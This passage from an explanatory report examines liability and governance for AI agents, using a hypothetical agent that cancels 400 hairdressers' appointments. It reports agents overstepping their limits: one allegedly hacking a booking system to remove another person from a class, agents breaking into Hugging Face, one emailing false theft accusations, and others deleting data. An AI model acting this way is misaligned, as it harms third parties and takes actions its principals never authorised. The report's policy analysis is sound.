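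The statistics support this explanation fairly well. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher on safety than a team. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to four points. But they did not assign those behaviours at random, so something else could have caused both the testing and the better scores. They also relied on another AI model to identify the behaviours from transcripts. That model already had each run's result, which could have influenced its labels despite instructions to rely on quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

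The researchers found that group chats and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements for everyone and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. In the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of a single agent. It did the same for most models in the news task, though teams running on Claude Opus 4.6 remained eight points behind.

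All five models were Anthropic's, and the tasks forced a choice that many office jobs don't. Still, the remedy is easy enough to try. In Dana's case, the shop could have one agent check each finished reference against the original request and let it remove anything beyond names, job titles and dates.

### Objections to the frameworks

Nobody has to follow these frameworks. Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains that compliance with Singapore's is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The careless employers who most need the framework are the least likely to read it, though voluntary guidance can also influence what a court regards as reasonable care. Blycha and colleagues argue that after so many published incidents, a company ought to know that an agent may exceed its instructions, and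 that a responsible director couldn't deploy one without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it.

Cost is a more serious problem for small employers. PwC Singapore divides responsibility for a single report-writing system among a business owner, a risk team, a development team and the people who check the reports. The kitchenware shop may have one person for all four jobs. IMDA advises companies to ask vendors for restricted credentials and access logs, and to use the agent for fewer tasks if the vendor doesn't provide them. A small shop has little power to negotiate, but it can choose a different product.

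Vendors should build as many of the controls as they can into their products. When Railway made deletions reversible for 48 hours, it protected every customer at once, including those who had never thought about agents. Having each customer design its own safeguard would have been far more expensive and less reliable. The same is true when a payment company lets shops set a daily refund limit for an agent.

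The hardest objection to answer is that there is little evidence the frameworks reduce harm. In IMDA's case studies, companies describe their own systems and tend to measure savings. Dayos reports that replacing its old ticketing software cut licence costs by $121,000 a year. Cyber Sierra reports that its agents took 15 minutes to complete a security questionnaire that used to take more than 100 hours. Neither company gives the number of harmful errors before and after it added controls.

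Some controls need less evidence than others. A payment account that rejects refunds above £100 will stop an agent from refunding £5,000, but we need a trial to know whether agent cards, training courses or a responsibility chart lead to fewer wrongly refused customers. Until somebody runs such trials, a small employer should probably spend its money on enforced limits, separate backups and a person who answers complaints. It can test the limits by telling the agent to refund £101 and checking that the payment fails.

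## How should the law divide the losses an agent causes?

Limits and logs won't prevent every mistake, so the law has to decide who bears the loss when an agent makes one. For most agents at work, the deployer should probably pay, even if it was careful, and then recover what it can from the vendor. Existing law often makes the victim prove carelessness, and it gives the least help to people who have lost only money.

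Suppose a company in California manages appointments for 40 self-employed hairdressers, using an AI agent it bought from a vendor. When another hairdresser leaves the service, a manager tells the agent to clear her diary. The agent does so, then cancels 400 appointments with the other 40. The customers go elsewhere. At $60 an appointment, the hairdressers lose $24,000, an average of $600 each.

Who bears that loss depends on the rule. The table leaves aside any contract between the hairdressers and the company.

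| Rule | What the hairdressers must show | Who bears the $24,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company took too little care | The company if it was careless, otherwise the hairdressers |
| Automatic liability, as for staff | A human assistant who did the same would have been at fault | The company |
| Strict liability | The agent caused the loss | The company |
| Product liability | The agent was defective and the loss is of a kind the rule covers | The hairdressers, because they lost only money |
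| Legal personhood for the agent | The agent itself was at fault | The agent's own funds, then the hairdressers |

### Negligence in numbers

A negligence claim, like Moffatt's against Air Canada, depends on whether the company took reasonable care. American judges sometimes apply Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test, under which a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the losses it can be expected to prevent.

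Suppose the company could have had an employee confirm any instruction that cancels more than ten appointments. The check would have cost $3,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of the $24,000 loss from 20% to 5%.

| | Without the step | With the step |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the loss | 20% | 5% |
| Expected loss | $4,800 | $1,200 |
| Cost of the step | $0 | $3,000 |
| Total | $4,800 | $4,200 |

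The step costs $3,000 and prevents $3,600 in expected losses, so omitting it is careless and the company pays. If the step cost $4,000, omitting it would be reasonable and the hairdressers would bear the loss.

The best argument for negligence is that it requires only precautions that are worth their cost. It can also adapt as agents and safeguards change. Ketan Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence for companies that build general-purpose models, and describes it as the common law's most flexible kind of claim.

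The main objection is that nobody knows the numbers this precisely. If the chance without the step were 15%, the step would save only $2,400 and the company could reasonably omit it. The step may also work less well than the company assumes. If it stopped only 13.6% of these incidents, the refusal rate in Anthropic's test of reviewers, it would save about $650 a year, and a court might decide that the company was right to omit it.

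The hairdressers must also prove that the missing step caused their loss. The $3,000 step would have prevented three of every four such incidents, so it probably would have prevented theirs. A $1,000 step that cuts the chance of an incident from 20% to 12% would reduce expected losses by $1,920, so omitting it would be careless. But it would have prevented only two incidents in five, so the company could be careless and still win, unless the log showed that the step would have stopped this mistake.

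The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* raises a legal version of the responsibility gap, in which fault is hard to assign when nobody anticipated the result. But as in Dana's case, foreseeing the kind of harm can be enough to establish fault. Blycha and colleagues make this point about negligence law and add that an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk.

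Victims may be able to prove fault without explaining what happened inside the model. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior says that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. An agent that cancels 400 appointments after an instruction about one diary looks like a similar case. The inference is much weaker for a single wrong refusal, because there might have been a good reason for it.

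Even a careless company may avoid liability, because American and English courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases. They worry that one mistake could make a company liable to an unlimited number of people. The hairdressers have a better chance than strangers because the company took on the job of managing their diaries. However, a court might tell them to rely on their contract instead.

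### Treating the agent like a member of staff

If a human assistant had carelessly cancelled the 400 appointments, the company would have been liable however well it had trained her. Employers are automatically liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, a rule lawyers call *respondeat superior*. If the rule were extended to AI agents, the hairdressers would not have to argue over the confirmation step.

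The case for holding a company liable for its agent's mistakes is that the company chose to use the agent, profits from it and can insure against those mistakes. Ayres and Balkin (2024) add in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that replacing a person with an AI agent generally shouldn't lower the duty of care people owe. Otherwise a company could reduce its liability by using an agent instead of an employee.

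One obstacle is that the rule requires an employee who did something wrong, and many legal wrongs depend on a state of mind. In many places, for example, an employer is protected from liability for a false reference unless it acted with malice. The agent that accused Dana of theft had no malice, so if the law is read literally, the kitchenware shop might never lose that protection.

Ayres and Balkin would judge AI by objective standards instead. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ask whether the people who designed and used it met a standard of reasonable care. In Dana's case, a court would ask whether it was reasonable to let software search old emails and send accusations to strangers, not whether anyone acted out of ill will.

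This treats software more harshly than people, since an honest but careless clerk might keep the protection. Ayres and Balkin defend the difference by arguing that the law considers a speaker's state of mind mainly to protect human liberty, because people who fear being sued for honest mistakes may stay silent. Today's programs have no liberty to protect and don't fear lawsuits. But their users might, and an employer that fears liability for every reference may stop giving any.

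Their proposal also leaves open who pays when a careful company's agent behaves unreasonably. They say the objective standard might be negligence, strict liability or the highest level of care, depending on the job. Suppose the hairdressers' company had added the confirmation step and the agent still cancelled 400 appointments. The hairdressers would bear the loss under a test of the company's care, but would be compensated under a test of the agent's conduct. The second test fits better with their argument about replacing people.

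Employers also escape automatic liability when an employee abandons the job for purposes of her own, which judges call a "frolic". *Acting with AI* (2026) applies this idea to agents that drift from their task. The comparison needs care, because an agent has no private errands. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The alleged conduct was extreme, but it was still an attempt to do what he had asked. If extreme behaviour counted as a frolic, victims would lose their claims in the worst cases.

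Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling human agents, will work on AI agents. That is a good reason not to rely on agency law to control software, but a weaker objection to making employers pay, because employers still respond to incentives. A fairer objection is that a small company would pay for faults in a model it can't inspect, so it also needs a realistic way to recover money from the vendor.

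### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from defending itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0. Labour unions supported the bill, while the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

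The law is narrow. As the law firm Jones Walker points out, it doesn't create strict liability, so the hairdressers still need a legal claim and the evidence to prove it. California Civil Code's *Civil Code section 1714.46* also preserves the company's other defences. The company could still argue:

- that it didn't cause the loss, perhaps because a flood had closed the salons that day anyway;
- that nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm;
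- that somebody else was partly at fault, such as the vendor.

Defendants could use the argument about foreseeability to raise the banned defence in different words. "The agent acted by itself" and "nobody could have predicted what the agent did" are often the same claim. Courts can distinguish them by asking whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, as Blycha and colleagues suggest, but the statute doesn't require this.

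If a court found the company 70% at fault and the vendor 30%, the vendor's share would be $7,200. In California, a plaintiff can collect all of a financial loss from any defendant who is jointly liable for it. The hairdressers could therefore collect the full $24,000 from the company, which would then have to seek the $7,200 from the vendor.

### Strict liability, dogs and wolves

Under strict liability, the company pays because its agent caused the loss, and the hairdressers don't have to show that anyone was careless. A company that expects to pay every claim would still add the confirmation step, because it cuts the company's total yearly cost from $4,800 to $4,200. Strict liability differs from negligence mainly in who bears the remaining $1,200 of expected loss.

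That difference can affect whether the company uses an agent at all. Suppose the agent saves the company $4,000 a year compared with an assistant who would never make this mistake. Under negligence, the company spends $3,000 on the step and gains $1,000, while the hairdressers bear an expected loss of $1,200. Together they are $200 worse off than if the company had kept the assistant. Under strict liability, the company bears the $1,200 too, so it would do better to keep the assistant.

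The law already applies strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues for extending it to advanced AI, because a serious risk can remain even when everyone takes reasonable care. Gabriel Weil compares developing the most advanced models to keeping wild animals, according to Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*. These comparisons fit a developer testing a model that can break into other companies' systems much better than a hairdresser using an agent to manage appointments.

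Critics say strict liability would discourage useful products as well as reckless ones. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes applying it to every AI harm. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Blycha and colleagues fear that companies would hesitate to use agents if they could not practically insure against the liability.

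*Charter of the AI Forest*, a Harvard proposal by Seán Boddy and colleagues, takes a more selective approach borrowed from medieval England. It sorts agents by how dangerous they are and whether anyone owns them (Legal Theory Blog, *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest*, 2026). The scheme has four kinds of animal (Farrar, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, 2026).

| | Somebody owns it | Nobody identifiable owns it |
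|---|---|---|
| Low danger | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
| High danger | Pit bull: software that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) classes Air Canada's chatbot as a "Pomeranian", an agent with an owner who pays for the losses it causes. The hairdressers' agent is one too. Under the article's proposal, every owned agent would carry a "digital collar", an identifier giving its abilities and the person or company responsible for it. Like the register that Blycha and colleagues propose, the collar would mainly help those who deal with an unknown agent, such as a restaurant that receives 400 cancellations from one. A bank could also block agents without a collar from its website.

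For agents with no identifiable owner, Boddy and colleagues propose a form of incorporation. An incorporated agent would need assets or insurance before it could use the open internet. They think some ownerless agents might sign up voluntarily to get access.

It is hard to know how many such agents exist or will exist. As an example of a wolf, Farrar cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But those agents had an identifiable developer. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI in November over that incident and others, alleging that the company tested powerful models without adequate safeguards.

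The old law of animals is also less generous to victims than the comparison suggests. Under Britain's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a tiger is strictly liable for the harm it does, but the keeper of a dog is generally liable only if they knew about the trait that made it dangerous. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers a similar law for AI agents, with the user as keeper, and notes that a user may not know an agent is dangerous if it misbehaves only at random. Under such a law, the hairdressers might get nothing the first time their company's agent cancelled the wrong appointments, and be compensated only if it happened again.

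### Product liability

Product liability moves the loss to whoever made or sold the agent. The best argument for it is that it gives vendors a reason to build in safeguards, which usually cost less than having each customer add its own. For example, each company that uses the scheduling agent might spend $3,000 a year on its own confirmation step. A vendor with 500 customers might be able to prevent the same mistake by building in a limit on cancellations for $50,000, or $100 per customer.

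In the United States, this liability is less strict than its reputation suggests. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* explains that an influential 1998 restatement of the law calls for weighing the risks of a product's design against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence. The hairdressers would have to argue that the vendor should have included the limit. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, the law developed around physical products and doesn't fit software well.

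A more serious problem for the hairdressers is that American product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial losses, which courts leave to contracts. Even if the vendor's design were plainly defective, the claim would still fail.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive has the same gap. It covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for a defect that injures someone, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A company can't exclude this liability to an injured person by contract.

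The directive compensates individuals for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. If the same scheduling agent cancelled dialysis appointments in Dublin, a patient who fell ill as a result might well have a claim against the vendor. Hairdressers there wouldn't, because they lost income and the diaries the agent damaged were business records. PocketOS, whose business data an agent deleted, would have had the same difficulty.

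The directive doesn't cover discrimination either. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a program that ranks older applicants lower doesn't make anyone physically unsafe. The rejected applicant has to use discrimination law, under which the vendor's liability is still uncertain, as *Mobley v. Workday* shows.

The directive excludes these losses partly because they can spread widely. An agent that injures people usually harms only a few, but thousands of businesses may each lose some trade if it publishes a wrong price or closes a booking system. That is a reason to limit compensation, but it hardly justifies denying it to 40 hairdressers whose losses are easy to count.

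A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of the missing cases. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, in certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. It left the types of loss to national law, so it could have covered discrimination and some financial losses, but it would not have removed the need to prove fault. The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*).

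Some legislators want the withdrawn proposal back. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Parliament's centrist parties disagree, and quotes a Green member who said nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. An agent that loses people's money would illustrate the gap better, because the product directive already covers exploding chargers.

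### Making the agent a legal person

Some scholars would let victims sue the agent itself. Companies are already legal persons, which means they can own property, make contracts and appear in court even though they aren't human.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) probably makes the best case for something similar. It proposes "A-corps", companies built around AI agents and owned by people. Outsiders could use the registration to find out which agent they were dealing with and which assets backed it. The owners could lose their stake if the agent did harm, so they would have a reason to supervise it. The paper does not rule out making owners liable for more than their stake if experience shows a need.

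Suppose the scheduling agent belonged to an A-corp with $5,000. The hairdressers would share that money, about $125 each, and bear the other $19,000 in losses unless a court made the owner pay. Courts can do this when an owner abuses a company's separate legal status, but the hairdressers would have to pay to argue the case. Requiring a minimum level of insurance would protect them better. Their compensation would then result from the insurance requirement, which the law could impose on the original company without creating a second company.

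In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a legal status for advanced robots, and more than 150 experts signed a letter against the idea. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Many lawyers reject AI personhood because they fear companies would use it to protect their own money from damages claims.

They also doubt that an agent resembles the nonhuman persons the law already recognises. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have always acted through human officeholders, whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such person behind it, and giving it legal status wouldn't supply one.

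Others think personhood is unnecessary. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that courts can get the practical benefits of personhood without deciding what AI is, by attributing an agent's conduct to the people and companies behind it. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), Jason Allen and Florian Gamper also insist that liability must attach to people or existing legal persons, but they reject the view that AI is a mere tool.

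These objections are convincing for agents at work, because an employer has nearly always put the agent there. They are less convincing for an agent that has its own money and no identifiable owner, because there is nobody to attribute the agent's conduct to.

### How contracts move the loss

Whatever the law's general rule is, companies can shift much of the loss among themselves by contract. Vendors commonly disclaim any promise that their software will be free of errors and limit their liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If the hairdressers' company pays $200 a month for the agent, the most it could recover from the vendor is $2,400, a tenth of the loss, even if the vendor's update caused the mistake.

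An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses from certain claims. AI vendors often promise to cover claims that their models infringed copyright, but they are less willing to cover mistakes an agent makes in a customer's business. Some contracts instead require the customer to indemnify the vendor against claims over what the customer built. ActuIA reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the client.

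Vendors can reasonably defend these terms because they don't know whether a customer will use an agent to schedule haircuts or heart operations, and they can charge less if they don't have to cover both. But a company with 40 hairdressers has no power to negotiate. It usually has to read the terms to find out how the risk is divided, and it may not read them.

PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which warns that contracts between vendors and businesses "do not bind consumers or regulators". Those contracts don't bind the hairdressers either, but the hairdressers have probably signed their own terms with the company and may get nothing if those terms exclude lost income. Consumer law often overrides such exclusions, but it generally doesn't protect people who sign as businesses, however small.

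Developers don't assume that contracts will protect them completely. In its 2024 annual report, Microsoft warned investors that poor development or deployment of AI, by Microsoft "or others", could cause harm, and that its use of AI could lead to legal liability. The words "or others" are broad enough to include customers who set up an agent badly. Lawyers write these warnings to cover almost anything, so the warnings are weak evidence of how likely lawsuits over customers' agents are. But they make it difficult for a developer to say later that it didn't foresee being sued over one.

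### What insurers will cover

Insurance would make the deployer's liability easier to bear, because a company that might struggle to find $24,000 at once could pay a yearly premium instead. The premium could also encourage precautions. If the confirmation step cuts the expected loss by $3,600 a year, an insurer could offer a discount large enough to pay for it.

But some insurers are withdrawing cover for these risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims over generative AI from general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes. An exclusion like Berkley's matters more to the hairdressers, because general liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage.

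Insurers have good reason to be nervous about AI agents, because one faulty model update could cause the same mistake at a thousand companies overnight, while human assistants make different mistakes on different days. If each company's claim were $24,000, the total would be $24 million. Insurers also have few past claims from which to estimate how often this might happen.

Some companies now sell insurance against losses caused by AI. In 2025 Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. A buyer should check what level of performance counts as expected. If tests showed that an agent mishandles one cancellation in 100, and it continues to do so at that rate, the policy may not pay for those mistakes. The startup AIUC combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits, which could help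 an employer that can't test agents itself.

### Who is left with the loss

People with small losses are the most likely to go without compensation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) cites an agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs, which is too little to sue over. A hairdresser who has lost $600 could go to a small claims court, but she would have to give up another day's work.

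If few victims claim, companies also have less reason to take care. Lawfare explains that a company may skip a precaution that costs more than the claims it expects. Suppose only ten of the 40 hairdressers would sue. The company would then expect to pay $6,000 after an incident, so the confirmation step would save it only $900 a year, less than the $3,000 it costs. Strict liability wouldn't solve this, because the other 30 still wouldn't claim. A regulator that could order the company to repay all 40 would solve the problem.

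Others, like some rejected job applicants, never learn that they have a claim. The person who lost his place in the Australian fitness class might have assumed it was an ordinary booking error. Who gets compensated therefore depends as much on audit logs and duties to inform people as on the liability rule.

If an agent's instruction leads to a physical injury at work, workers' compensation usually pays the employee regardless of fault, but it doesn't cover lost wages when an agent deletes her shifts by mistake. To recover those, she has to bring a claim under her contract or wage law against an employer she probably wants to keep working for.

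Finally, a victim can win a claim and still not be paid if the deployer has no money and its insurer has excluded AI. Most countries addressed this problem for cars by requiring drivers to buy insurance, and many set up funds for the victims of uninsured drivers. Requiring insurance for every scheduling agent would be excessive, and insurers may not yet offer it at a sensible price. The requirement would be easier to justify for agents that can move large sums of other people's money or cancel medical care.
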